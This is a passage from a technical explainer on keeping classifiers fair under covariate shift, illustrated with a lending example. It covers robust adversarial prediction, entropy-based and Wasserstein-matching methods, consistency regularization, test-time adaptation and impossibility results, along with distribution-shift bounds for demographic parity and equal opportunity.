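This formula differs from logistic regression only in the ratio in front, which is the inverse of the importance weight. Suppose the ratio multiplies a value of 2 for some applicant. If such applicants are equally common in both populations, the ratio is 1 and the prediction is 0.88. If they are four times as common in the target, the ratio is 0.25, the log-odds fall to 0.5 and the prediction is 0.62. If the source has none of them, as with applicants with grade 4, the ratio is 0 and the prediction is 0.5, so the method does not need overlap.

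Training adjusts θ until the predictions reproduce the chosen statistics on the source records. No record gets a large weight in this step, so a few unusual records cannot dominate the fit as they can under reweighting. Liu and Ziebart also proved that reweighted logistic regression is a special case of their game, obtained by assuming that the reweighted source statistics hold in the target. They consider this assumption very strong.

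A 2014 study compared the robust predictor with plain and reweighted logistic regression on four public datasets, drawing 50 biased source samples from each. It measured log loss in base 2, so predicting 0.5 for everyone scores 1. The robust predictor scored better than 1 on all four datasets. Logistic regression, plain or reweighted, scored significantly worse than 1 on three of them, even with heavy regularization. Both versions beat the robust predictor on the fourth, which contains nursery school applications, because the patterns they extrapolated from the source happened to hold in the target.

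### What the matched statistics leave open

The choice of φ matters more here than in ordinary logistic regression, as group B in the lender example shows. If the group sizes are the same in both regions, the ratios of source to target density at grades 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.71, 1.25 and 2.5. The table gives the robust predictor's repayment probabilities for three choices of φ.

| Statistics matched for group B | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
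|---|---|---|---|
| Number of repayers | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Number of repayers and sum of their grades | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.87 |
| Number of repayers at each grade | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The last row has the true rates. When the number of repayers at each grade is fixed, the adversary has no choices left and θ offsets the ratios. When only the total is fixed, the applicants with the best grade look like the worst risks. The predictions must average 0.425 over the source, and giving the low ones to grade 3, which is rare in the target, keeps predictions there as close to 0.5 as possible. Liu and Ziebart warn of this effect and advise choosing statistics that prevent it.

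The middle row uses first-order statistics, as Rezaei and colleagues did in their experiments. In this example, ordinary logistic regression on the grade would have recovered the true rates exactly, because the log-odds of repayment rise by equal steps across grades. As with the nursery data, training against worst-case labels reduces accuracy when the simple model is right.

### Adding equal opportunity

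Rezaei and colleagues add a fairness penalty to the quantity over which the players compete:

min over P, max over Q, of E_trg[−log P(Y | X, A)] + μ × (TPR(1) − TPR(0))

Groups are numbered 0 and 1, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The true positive rate of group k is

TPR(k) = E_trg[1(A = k) · Q(1 | X, A) · P(1 | X, A)] / g̃(k)

where 1(A = k) is 1 for members of group k and 0 for everyone else, and g̃(k) is the estimated share of the target that both belongs to group k and has a positive outcome. Each person counts towards the rate in proportion to the probability that Q gives to a positive outcome.

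The penalty for demographic parity would not contain Q, and the gap would remain a linear constraint on P. The penalty for equal opportunity contains the product of P and Q because the target's outcomes are unknown. As a result, P and Q no longer coincide, and the closed formula no longer applies.

The method substitutes its own estimates for two unknown quantities. Q replaces the missing outcomes in the numerator. The denominator g̃(k) is also unknown, so Rezaei and colleagues first fit the robust predictor without a penalty, apply it to the target sample, and add up its predictions for each group. They then constrain Q to match these totals. The middle row of the table gives an estimated repayment rate for group B of 0.7 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.87, or 0.323 with unrounded values, close to the true 0.32.

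For each person, P now solves

log-odds of P = [P_src(x, a) / P_trg(x, a)] × θ · (φ(x, 1) − φ(x, 0)) + λ(a) + μ · f(a) · P

with f(1) = 1 / g̃(1) and f(0) = −1 / g̃(0). The multiplier λ(a) makes Q match the guessed total for group a. Since P is on both sides, the computer finds it by bisection. The matching Q is

Q = P / (1 − μ · f(a) · P · (1 − P))

A prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a Q of 0.67 when μ · f(a) is 1 and to a Q of 0.40 when it is −1. The predictor thus scores one group below the adversary's probabilities and the other above them, which moves the two true positive rates towards each other.

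The density ratio does not multiply the two group terms, so a person from a part of the target that the source does not cover can get a score other than the 0.5 that the 2014 method gives. All uncovered members of a group get the same score, which λ(a) and μ determine.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate the ratio of source to target density for every record.
2. Fit the robust predictor without a penalty and use it to guess each group's positive outcomes in the target.
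3. Pick a value of μ.
4. Compute P and Q. Adjust θ until Q reproduces the source statistics, and λ until Q reproduces the guessed totals on the target. Repeat until both settle.
5. Compute the fairness gap on the target, with Q in place of the missing outcomes. If it is close to zero, stop. Otherwise move μ by bisection and return to step 4.

For a fixed μ the problem is convex, so step 4 finds the best solution. Step 5 works if the estimated gap rises or falls steadily with μ near zero. Rezaei and colleagues assume this is true when the constraints restrict Q enough.

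### Tests on shifts along the first principal component

Rezaei and colleagues tested equal opportunity on four public datasets. COMPAS covers 6,167 defendants, grouped by race, and the task is to predict reoffending. The German credit data cover 1,000 borrowers, grouped by gender. The Drug data describe the personality and drug use of 1,885 people, grouped by race. The Arrhythmia data have 279 features but cover only 452 patients, grouped by gender.

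They created the shifts by sampling records according to their first principal component, the weighted sum of features along which the records vary most. They drew target records with probabilities from a normal curve centred on the component's mean. For source records, the curve was the same in one setting, moderately displaced and narrower in the second, and strongly displaced and narrower in the third. Each sample took 40% of the dataset without replacement. In an example from the German data, the source and target means differed by 0.07, 1.24 and 1.81 in the three settings. Selection depended only on features and group, so covariate shift held by construction.

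The result for each of the twelve settings was an average over ten samplings. The six comparison methods were logistic regression, reweighted logistic regression, Liu and Ziebart's predictor, the group thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, and fair logistic regression both with and without weights.

Rezaei and colleagues report the smallest gap in 10 of the 12 settings in the preprint and in 11 in the version published in May 2021. Their reported prediction error on COMPAS is the lowest of all methods in the preprint, but higher than that of two rivals in the published version. To handle extreme density ratios, they add a small constant to the densities in the preprint and cap the ratio of source to target density at 10 in the published version. This change seems likely to explain some of the differences in the results.

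On the German data, the method had the smallest gap in all three settings, with competitive error. Liu and Ziebart's predictor has no fairness penalty, but unlike most rivals it did not get less fair as the shift grew. On COMPAS, the best μ was close to zero under the larger shifts, so the penalty had little to correct. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the robust predictor itself. On the Drug data, the method did worse than Hardt and colleagues' thresholds when there was almost no shift, but had the smallest gap and the lowest error as the shift increased. On Arrhythmia, it had the smallest gap and slightly higher error than some rivals, but each target sample held only about 180 patients.

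Rezaei and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tune the regularization for the target without target outcomes, so they chose its strength from seven values in a setting with no shift. They also acknowledged that the method depends crucially on accurate density ratios. They estimated the densities from only the first two principal components. On some Drug samples the results were very sensitive to these estimates, and two components worked much better than one.

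This setup favours the method, because it estimates density along the same direction in which the experimenters created the shift. A real shift could involve features that contribute little to the first two components, and the estimated ratios would not reflect it. Rezaei and colleagues themselves called for tests on naturally biased data, and the method did badly in a later comparison.

### Are the true outcomes among those the adversary can choose?

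Training against worst-case labels protects the lender only if the true repayment probabilities are among the cases considered. They must reproduce both the matched source statistics and the guessed group totals on the target.

The first condition is easy to meet under covariate shift with a large source sample. It also allows some changes in repayment behaviour. If group B's rates in the new region were 0.15, 0.7 and 0.7, Q could still equal them, because they would imply the same number of repayers in the source and the same sum of grades. If a recession cut only the grade 2 rate, from 0.5 to 0.3, Q could not equal the true rates.

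The group totals must be matched exactly, so any error in the guess rules out the true repayment rates. The middle row of the table is again an example, with the lender's original rule of accepting grades 2 and 3. The source statistics alone allow anything from repayment rates of 0.075, 1 and 0.55, which give group B a true positive rate of 0.83, to rates of 0.3, 0.1 and 1, which give it 0.36. Adding the guessed repayment rate of 0.323 leaves only the predictions in that row, with a true positive rate of 0.49. The correct figure is 0.5625, so an error of 0.003 in the group's repayment rate produces an error of 0.07 in the quantity the lender wants to equalize. Regularization loosens the match to the source statistics but not to the group totals.

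Even when the truth is within reach, the method does not guarantee a small gap. For every Q that the constraints allow, the solution of the game ensures that

log loss + μ × gap ≤ value of the game

This limits only the sum, so the gap can be correspondingly larger if the true outcomes give a lower log loss than the adversary's. When μ is near zero, the inequality puts almost no limit on the gap. Step 5 makes the gap zero for one particular Q, but the lender has no guarantee that it is zero for the other outcomes that the source data permit.

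### What happens if the density ratios are wrong?

The game assumes that the density ratios are known. If the true ratio for some applicants is 1 but the estimate is 0.25, the prediction drops from 0.88 to 0.62, even though the evidence about them is the same. Overestimating the ratio restores the overconfidence that the method was meant to remove. Liu and Ziebart set density estimation aside as a separate problem. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) estimated the ratios for a related predictor with logistic regression and used regularization to keep them from becoming extreme.

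Avoiding large weights therefore does not avoid the estimation problem. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that, in reweighting, errors in the ratio carry over into the fitted model. They can also affect measurements of fairness. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) studied regression, where the prediction is a number rather than a class, and found that switching the ratio estimator could change which of two algorithms looked fairer. Although they used the ratio to measure fairness rather than to reweight, a lender could reasonably repeat the whole procedure with several estimators to see whether the answer holds.

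### Do near-even predictions serve a poorly covered group?

The density ratio pulls predictions towards 0.5 for groups with few source records. Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability of 0.7, and two applicants have the same score of 2 before scaling. The applicant from a well-covered group gets 0.88 and a loan. The applicant from a group with a ratio of 0.25 gets 0.62 and is turned down, because the lender has collected too little data on similar applicants.

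The fairness penalty can raise such a group's scores or lower the other group's, but it cannot help the classifier separate repayers from defaulters among people whom the source does not cover. For example, a lender might grant loans at random, with each applicant's chance of a loan equal to their predicted probability of repayment. With scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, group A has a true positive rate of 0.57 and a false positive rate of 0.32. If everyone in group B scores 0.5, both of its rates are 0.5. The equal opportunity gap is only 0.07, yet group B's defaulters get loans as often as its repayers. Equalized odds would reveal the problem because it also compares false positive rates.

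There is still a good case for the cautious prediction. A confident extrapolation from other people's records can be badly wrong, and then applicants from the poorly covered group either miss loans they could repay or take on debts they cannot. With a score near 0.5, the lender can at least see where it lacks evidence. That helps the group if the lender then collects outcomes for it or reviews its applications individually, but does little if the lender applies the same cutoff to these scores as to everyone else's.

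## Matching groups and self-training on unlabelled target data

Liu and Ziebart's predictor moves towards 0.5 where the source has little data. Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness under Covariate Shift*, instead train a neural network to make confident predictions in those parts of the target, and to represent the two groups alike in the unlabelled target sample.

The network has two parts. An encoder turns a person's features into a list of numbers called a representation, and a classifier turns the representation into a probability p of the positive outcome. Neither part receives the group attribute. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

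source log loss + λ₁ · E_trg[exp(−r(X)) · H(X)] + λ₂ · W

Here r(x) = P_src(x) / P_trg(x) is the inverse of the density ratio, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the second and third terms. H(x) is the entropy of the prediction, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The weight on H(x), exp(−r(x)), is 1 for people who never occur in the source, 0.37 for people equally common in both populations, and close to 0 for people much more common in the source.

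W is the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' representations in the target sample. It measures how far the members of one group would have to move to reproduce the distribution of the other. If the credit grade itself were the representation, 20% of group B would have to move from grade 1 to grade 2, and 15% from grade 2 to grade 3, to match group A in the new region. The average squared move would be 0.35, and W would be its square root, 0.59.

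### What matching ensures

If the two groups' representations have exactly the same distribution in the target population, any rule that uses only the representation accepts both groups at the same rate. Matching can therefore achieve demographic parity without outcomes from that population. An approximate match guarantees less. If everyone in group A scores 0.501 and everyone in group B scores 0.499, the scores differ by only 0.002, but a cutoff of 0.5 accepts all of group A and none of group B.

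An exact match can also discard useful information. When the grade is the only feature, the encoder can match the groups in the new region only by giving all three grades the same representation, so the lender has to treat all applicants alike.

Matching does not ensure equalized odds, because it does not control which members of each group receive the positive predictions. The lender's earlier repair for demographic parity also left the true positive rates unequal. Matching does give equalized odds if people with the same representation have the same chance of a positive outcome in both groups. That would make the groups' overall outcome rates equal, but in the new region they are 0.425 and 0.32. Matching repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters across groups would give equalized odds, but it requires outcomes that the target sample lacks.

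Havaldar and colleagues still use equalized odds as their main measure of fairness. In their experiments, the method usually achieved a better trade-off between equalized odds and error than its rivals did, which matching alone cannot explain. They also cite a bound by Zhao and Gordon on the difference in accuracy between groups. The bound is a sum, and matching removes only the term for the distance between the groups' representations, leaving the lowest error rates achievable for each group and how often the best decision rules for the two groups disagree.

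### The bound behind the entropy term

The entropy term comes from an upper bound on the target loss:

target loss ≤ source loss + ε · E_trg[exp(−r(X)) · H(X)]

The constant ε must be large enough that, everywhere in the target, the true probability of each outcome is at most ε times the probability the model gives it. The proof starts from an inequality that holds for every r ≥ 0:

1 ≤ r + exp(−r)

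Both sides equal 1 at r = 0, and the right side only grows from there. Now let ℓ(x) be the model's expected log loss on people with features x:

ℓ(x) = −P(Y = 1 | x) log p(x) − P(Y = 0 | x) log(1 − p(x))

Since ℓ is never negative, we can multiply both sides by it and average over the target:

E_trg[ℓ(X)] ≤ E_trg[r(X) · ℓ(X)] + E_trg[exp(−r(X)) · ℓ(X)]

The left side is the target loss. The first term on the right is the source loss, because r converts an average over the target into an average over the source, and ℓ(x) is the same in both populations. In the last term, replacing each true probability with ε times the model's probability shows that ℓ(x) is at most ε · H(x), which completes the proof.

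The published proof introduces ε earlier, when the factor in front is still 1 − r. That step fails where r exceeds 1, because the factor is then negative, but the theorem still holds with the steps in the order given here. The proof also needs P(Y | X) to stay the same, whereas Havaldar and colleagues assume this only for P(Y | X, A). Defining r for features and group together, and requiring ε to hold within each group, fixes this.

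The bound is loose even for a perfect model. If the network predicted group B's repayment rates exactly, ε would be 1 and the group's loss in the new region would be 0.54, but the bound would be 0.76. Lowering the entropy of these predictions would make them worse. At grade 2, for example, half the applicants repay, so the correct prediction is 0.5, but moving away from it in either direction lowers the entropy.

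The entropy term has a statistical advantage over reweighting. No weight exceeds 1, so its sampling error does not depend on the variance of the density ratio. Small target samples are still a problem. With the 50 target records that Havaldar and colleagues used and losses between 0 and 1, one term alone of their guarantee at 90% confidence is 0.58 times λ₁.

### Confident mistakes

The premise about ε is hardest to defend when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose 90% of applicants with grade 4 in the new region would repay, but the network predicts a repayment probability of 0.01 for them. Their average log loss is 4.1, but the entropy of the prediction is only 0.06. The bound holds with ε = 90. A user who had set ε to 5 would calculate a maximum loss of 0.28.

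Training on the entropy term makes this mistake worse. If the prediction falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the entropy drops to 0.008 while the true loss rises to 6.2. The ε that the bound requires rises to 900, but the method keeps ε fixed as part of λ₁.

Havaldar and colleagues try to keep ε small by first training the network on source data alone. This helps where the source has data, but the entropy term's weights are largest where the source has little. They also checked the premise by comparing a classifier trained on the source with one trained on the target. In each comparison, the ratio of their predicted probabilities exceeded 5 for at most four records. This is weak evidence for the premise, because both classifiers could be wrong in the same way and the records came from the source side of the split.

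### Learning the weights

The ratio r is unknown, and Havaldar and colleagues avoid estimating densities by training a second network, F, to take its place. F reads a person's representation and has to satisfy two constraints:

E_trg[F] = 1 and E_src[1 / F] = 1

The true ratio meets both constraints, since averaging P_src / P_trg over the target gives the total source probability, which is 1, and averaging P_trg / P_src over the source likewise gives 1. Squared penalties enforce the constraints. Training alternates between adjusting F to maximize the entropy term and adjusting the classifier to minimize the whole loss.

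Many other functions meet the constraints, including the constant 1, which contains no information about the shift. In the lender example, the true ratios for group B are 0.71, 1.25 and 2.5. If the classifier predicted the repayment rates exactly, the values of F that maximize the entropy term would be about 0.77, 0.97 and 2.66. The value for grade 2 would imply that this grade is slightly more common in the target than in the source, when it is actually less common. This happens because predictions for grade 2 have the highest entropy, so the learned weights reflect the classifier's uncertainty as well as the shift. In practice, Havaldar and colleagues found that F was mostly below 1 on target records and above 1 on source records, as it should be.

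### When only one group moves

Havaldar and colleagues introduced the term asymmetric covariate shift for cases where P(X | A) changes in one group but not the other, as in the lender's new region. They had in mind online advertising, where large advertisers dominate the training data and small ones look quite different at deployment.

Matching on the target alone has a weakness under this kind of shift. Suppose group A has the same applicants in both populations. Half have grade 1 and repay at a rate of 0.2, and half have grade 3 and repay at a rate of 0.8. Group B consists of shopkeepers in the source and farmers in the target. Half the farmers have irrigated land and repay at a rate of 0.7, and the other half repay at a rate of 0.3.

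An encoder can match the groups exactly by representing irrigated farmers like grade 3 applicants and the others like grade 1 applicants, or the other way round. Either way, all the labelled records with those representations come from group A, so the classifier accepts anyone represented like a grade 3 applicant. If the encoder pairs them the wrong way, both groups have an acceptance rate of 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is zero, but the true positive rate is 0.8 for group A and 0.3 for group B.

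The entropy term cannot detect the error, because the farmers' predictions are 0.2 and 0.8 under both pairings. The error is also consistent with the premise about ε, since 0.7 is only 3.5 times 0.2. Adding the entropy term did reduce error on both datasets where Havaldar and colleagues tested its effect under asymmetric shift, so real data may contain information that this example lacks. But a method needs some link between the farmers and labelled members of their own group to choose the right pairing reliably.

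### A fair teacher and a consistent student

An, Che and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, create such a link with transformations that should not change the label. For example, cropping or rotating a photograph of a face does not change the person's gender. A teacher model labels the unlabelled photographs, and a student model learns to give the same label to altered versions of them. A chain of small alterations can then carry labels from source photographs to target photographs.

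The theory divides people into subgroups by group and true outcome. It assumes that these subgroups never overlap, so people with the same features always have the same outcome. This is plausible for photographs but not for loans, since half of the lender's grade 2 applicants repay and half do not.

The main assumption is intra-group expansion. Two inputs are neighbours if they belong to the same subgroup and some transformation brings each close to a common point. Every set V that makes up at most a share α of its subgroup must have a neighbourhood with probability at least min(c · P(V), 1), for some c greater than 1. A small set of photographs that the teacher mislabels therefore has many correctly labelled neighbours, and a student that labels neighbours consistently cannot easily keep the mistakes.

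The theorem concerns an even mixture of source and target. The teacher must err on less than a third of every subgroup, with error rates that differ by at most γ between subgroups, and the expansion factor must exceed 3. The student may disagree with the teacher on at most a share μ of each subgroup, where μ is no larger than the teacher's lowest error rate. Among such students, training picks the one with the smallest worst-case inconsistency R, the largest share of any subgroup for which a transformation changes the prediction. With c now standing for the smaller of the expansion factor and the inverse of the limit on the teacher's error,

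equalized odds gap ≤ 2 / (c − 1) · (γ + μ + c · R)

For example, a perfectly consistent student has a gap of at most 0.05 if the teacher errs on 10% of every subgroup, μ is 0.1 and c is 5. If transformations change the student's answer for 2% of each subgroup, the limit doubles to 0.10.

The theorem assumes a teacher that is already reasonably accurate and fair on the target, which the user lacks. An and colleagues start from a model that is fair on the source and replace the teacher with the latest student after every pass through the data. They calculate the consistency loss separately for each subgroup, using the teacher's labels in place of outcomes, and give more weight to subgroups in which the teacher is confident about fewer cases. Without this step, a student may become consistent mainly on the subgroups that are already easy.

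In 2022 they tested the method on face photographs, with UTKFace as the source and FairFace as the target. The task was to predict gender, and the groups were defined by race. They started from LAFTR, which trains an encoder to hide the group from a second network. They compared their method with LAFTR alone, with LAFTR plus DANN, which makes source and target representations hard to tell apart, and with LAFTR plus FixMatch, a standard form of self-training. The gap in the table is the average of the true positive and false positive gaps, in percentage points.

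| Training method | Source: accuracy | Source: gap | Target: accuracy | Target: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 93.2% | 2.4 | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| LAFTR and DANN | 91.3% | 2.7 | 74.3% | 8.3 |
| LAFTR and FixMatch | 96.6% | 2.2 | 83.9% | 9.3 |
| An and colleagues | 96.1% | 2.6 | 85.5% | 5.7 |

Ordinary self-training made the classifier much more accurate on the target but hardly any fairer. Balancing the consistency loss improved both accuracy and fairness. Another combination with DANN had a slightly smaller gap of 5.3, but its accuracy was only 74.6%.

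The target photographs contributed less to fairness than one might expect. When An and colleagues applied the consistency loss to source photographs only, accuracy fell to 82.4% and became much more uneven across the four subgroups, but the gap was still 5.9. Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of transformations, falling to 77.3% when they allowed only cropping and flipping. For census records they used random perturbations, and a model trained on California became fairer in most other states, but they note that the limited transformations held the method back on such data. It is hard to say which changes to a loan application, for example, leave the outcome the same.

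They also argue that a classifier will stay fair when the distribution of a background factor changes, provided it is fair at every value of that factor. The argument also requires that, among people with the same outcome, the factor has the same distribution in both groups. The lender's new region does not meet this second condition.

### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar people similar predictions. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, found that a penalty for enforcing it can also adapt a model to a new population. The penalty, known as a graph Laplacian regularizer, is

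R(f) = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) · (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

where the sum covers all pairs of people in the pooled source and target samples, and K is large for pairs that the user considers similar. For individual fairness, these might be two biographies that differ only in names and pronouns. For adaptation, they might be applicants from two regions. If the lender regards grade 4 as similar to grade 3, the penalty pulls the prediction for grade 4 towards 0.8.

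Mukherjee and colleagues proved that, under covariate shift,

target error ≤ α · [source error + λ · R(f)] + β · R(f₀)

Here f₀(x) is the true P(Y = 1 | x), both errors measure the distance from f₀, λ is the strength of the penalty in training, and α and β depend on the loss, the penalty and the sample sizes. The proof requires chains of similar people that connect the target to the source. The last term is small only if people who are similar according to K have similar outcomes. In the farmer example, K would determine the pairing, so someone would have to know which farmers resemble which shopkeepers.

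They also showed that adaptation methods can produce individual fairness by treating the two groups as source and target. Suppose a person's features are X = MU + bZ + noise, where U is the relevant attributes, Z is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and U, Z and the noise are independent. If a linear map Φ gives both groups the same distribution, their mean representations, which differ by Φb, must be equal. So Φb = 0, and the representation does not vary along b, the direction in which group membership shifts the features. This depends on the relevant attributes having the same distribution in both groups. They do not in the lender's new region, so matching would remove part of the real difference in creditworthiness along with b.

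The 2022 experiments gave mixed support. One task was to predict occupations from biographies, scored by accuracy for whichever gender did worse in each occupation. Three individual fairness methods that used no target data raised this accuracy from 77.9% to about 80%. The method with the graph Laplacian penalty, which used unlabelled target data, reached only 77.6%. In the other direction, matching male and female biographies by Wasserstein distance made predictions less sensitive to names and pronouns, though a method designed for individual fairness did better. Researchers still use matching for both purposes. *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization* (2025) tests one method on demographic parity in the Adult dataset and on transferring a digit classifier between two sets of handwritten digits.

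### Adapting a model in use

Setting every weight in Havaldar and colleagues' entropy term to 1 gives plain entropy minimization. According to *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), this is now the dominant approach to test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model keeps learning from a stream of unlabelled inputs without access to the source data.

Recent results confirm that confidence is a poor guide to correctness. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), two runs on blurred images differed only in their random seed. They ended with entropies of 0.247 and 0.241 and accuracies of 45.1% and 34.6%, so the run with slightly lower entropy was much less accurate. Many methods adapt only on confident predictions, but in a test on image data in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), at least 46% of the selected predictions were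 wrong. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, found that the representations of misclassified images lie closer to the wrong class than to the right one, increasingly so as image quality worsens. If a shift affects one group more than another, entropy minimization could therefore reinforce more errors in that group.

Under label shift, a user can adapt without retraining the network. Asiaee and Aryan estimate each group's outcome rate from the unlabelled target data and change only the decision thresholds.

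Much of the recent work on fairness in test-time adaptation concerns models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a text. When such a model is used for image search, the query "a photo of a doctor" may return mostly men. Kamalaruban, Kempton and colleagues (2026), in *METHOD, SYSTEM, AND COMPUTER PROGRAM PRODUCT FOR FAIRNESS-AWARE TEST-TIME PROMPT TUNING*, propose lowering the entropy of the intended prediction while raising the entropy of a prediction of the spurious attribute. *Test-Time Debiasing with Probabilistic Prompts via Wasserstein Distance in Vision-Language Models* returns to Wasserstein matching, but applies it to the query instead of the people in the images.

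*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) corrects CLIP's results only for queries that seem likely to depend on a protected attribute. The method compares the best match's similarity to the query with its average similarity to descriptions of protected groups. If the difference is below 0.02, the method adds a reward for balanced results, updates the model a few times, and restores the original model before the next query. The aim resembles demographic parity, so the method needs no outcome data, but it needs a source dataset with group labels.

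With UTKFace as that source, the method reduced gender skew among the top 1,000 images from 0.218 to 0.080 on FairFace, and from 0.478 to 0.053 on FACET, a more varied image collection. Accuracy on general image classification rose from 68.3% to 70.4%. Age skew fell from 0.421 to 0.151 on UTKFace itself, but only from 0.657 to 0.641 on FairFace and from 0.744 to 0.742 on FACET.

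## What can be guaranteed when the target is unseen

An encoder that matches two groups on a sample from one target population may fail to match them in the next. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved that no useful transformation, applied once to a dataset, can ensure that every classifier later trained on it will be fair, as many researchers have hoped. This is because every classifier that accepts some people and rejects others is badly unfair on some population.

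### A bad population for every classifier

For any person in group A, either someone in group B gets the opposite decision from such a classifier, or everyone in group B gets the same decision as that person. In the second case, someone else in group A must get the opposite decision from everyone in group B, because the classifier does not treat everyone alike. Either way, the classifier accepts some kind of person in one group and rejects some kind of person in the other. In a population made up of only these two kinds, one group's acceptance rate is 1 and the other's is 0.

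For the lender, such a population has all of group A at grade 3 and all of group B at grade 1. The gaps in acceptance rate, true positive rate and false positive rate are all 1, although the repayment rate at each grade is the same as before. Overlap also holds, because both grades occur in both groups in the source, and the density ratios are only 4 and 2. Covariate shift and overlap make reweighting possible when the lender has a target sample, but by themselves they do not limit the gaps.

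For equalized odds, Lechner and colleagues assume that the features determine the outcome, so each kind of person either always repays or never does. They measure unfairness as the average of two gaps between the groups, one in the acceptance rate of repayers and one in that of defaulters. If both outcomes occur, a classifier has an unfairness of at least 0.5 on some population unless it accepts everyone, rejects everyone, is always right or is always wrong. Any other classifier accepts one kind of repayer and rejects another, or does the same with defaulters. If one of these kinds occurs in group A and the other in group B, a population of just those two has a gap of 1 in one of the rates, so the average is at least 0.5.

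The proof is weaker when one group has no members with the outcome in question. It then compares repayers in one group with defaulters in the other and counts the missing error rate as zero, which is more a convention than a finding of unfairness.

The result does not apply to a perfect classifier, which makes no errors in any population. The lender has no perfect rule based on grade, because at every grade some applicants repay and others default. When both outcomes are possible for every kind of person, the argument used for demographic parity applies unchanged, and every classifier that does not treat everyone alike has gaps of 1 in both rates on some population.

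Another theorem shows that knowing the features of the population is not enough if the prediction task can change. Suppose one company wants to predict loan repayment and another wants to predict insurance claims for the same people, and the groups differ in their rate of at least one of these outcomes. No transformed dataset can allow perfect predictions for both tasks and also ensure that every classifier trained on it satisfies equalized odds for both. If it allowed perfect predictions, someone could use the perfect predictor of claims to grant loans. (The theorem overlooks one exception, a pair of exactly opposite tasks such as predicting repayment and predicting default.)

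Lechner and colleagues explain that in most, if not all, of the many earlier papers reporting success with fair representations, the designer had data from the population on which fairness was measured. They doubt that this is realistic, since applicants to a university programme, for example, differ between universities and from year to year. They also give the example of a bank branch where the relative sizes of the two groups differ from those in the training data. This example fits the proof less well, because the proof works by changing the mix of people within each group.

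### What a limit on the shift restores

These results allow any target population, even one where everyone in one group has the best grade and everyone in the other has the worst. No lender expects such a region, and guarantees are still possible for less extreme populations. Chen, Raab and colleagues derived several in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022). For demographic parity, they measure the shift in each group by the variance of the density ratio w, which is zero if the group has not changed.

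Since w averages 1 over the source members of group a, the change in the group's acceptance rate is a covariance:

P_trg(Ŷ = 1 | a) − P_src(Ŷ = 1 | a) = E_src[(w − 1) · Ŷ | a] = Cov_src(w, Ŷ | a)

A covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. If β(a) is the group's acceptance rate in the source, the variance of Ŷ is β(a) · (1 − β(a)). Adding the largest possible change in each group to the gap in the source gives

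gap in target ≤ gap in source + Σₐ √(β(a) · (1 − β(a)) · Var_src(w | a))

In the new region, group A has not changed, and group B's weights of 1.4, 0.8 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.18. The bound is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.212, and the true gap is 0.2. The bound is slightly larger than the gap because grade 3 became rarer than grade 2, which adds to the variance without affecting acceptances.

The lender could calculate this only because it knew which group had moved. If it knows only that neither group's variance exceeds 0.18, it must allow for the groups moving in opposite directions, and the bound doubles to 0.424. This gap is attainable. Suppose 28.8% of group A has grade 1 and 35.6% has each of the other two grades, while 71.2% of group B has grade 1 and 14.4% has each of the other two. Both variances are then 0.18, and the acceptance rates are 0.712 and 0.288.

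Chen and colleagues state the bound for covariate shift, but it also holds if repayment behaviour changes, because the derivation does not involve outcomes. They point out that a group's acceptance rate can change most when it is near one half. With a variance of 0.18, a rate of 0.5 can change by up to 0.21 and a rate of 0.1 by up to 0.13.

The bound can be useless when there are many features, because the variance of the weights also reflects changes that do not affect the classifier's decisions. In the earlier case of sixteen features that each shift by half a standard deviation, the variance is about 54. For a classifier that accepts everyone above the old average on one feature, the bound allows the acceptance rate to change by 3.7, although it changes by only 0.19 and no rate can change by more than 1. If the user calculates the weights from that feature alone, the variance is 0.28 and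 the bound is 0.27. This bound is still valid because acceptance depends only on that feature.

Sometimes the classifier causes the shift, as when applicants just below a cutoff improve their scores to pass it. In one model that Chen and colleagues use, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applicants closer to the cutoff are more likely to succeed. If the cutoff is 0.5 and only applicants within 0.1 of it try, 5% of the group crosses. The variance of the weights is 0.067, so the bound on the change is 0.13. The published formula for this case omits the square root and gives a bound of 0.017, which is less than the actual change of 0.05.

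### Why equal opportunity is harder to bound

The change in a true positive rate depends on the repayment rate at every grade as well as on the acceptance rate. It is not a simple covariance, because the weights also appear in the denominator.

Chen and colleagues treat a group's feature distribution as a vector and show that the true positive rate depends only on the vector's direction after projection onto a certain plane. Limiting how far the vector can move from the source therefore limits this direction, which gives a lowest and a highest possible rate for each group. The largest possible gap between two groups is one group's highest rate minus the other's lowest. They concede that the result is not an easily interpreted formula. It also does not require probabilities to be nonnegative, so the range may include rates that no real population could produce.

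With only three grades, the lender can find the range more directly. A group's true positive rate is below some value t exactly when

E_src[w · P(Y = 1 | x) · (Ŷ − t)] < 0

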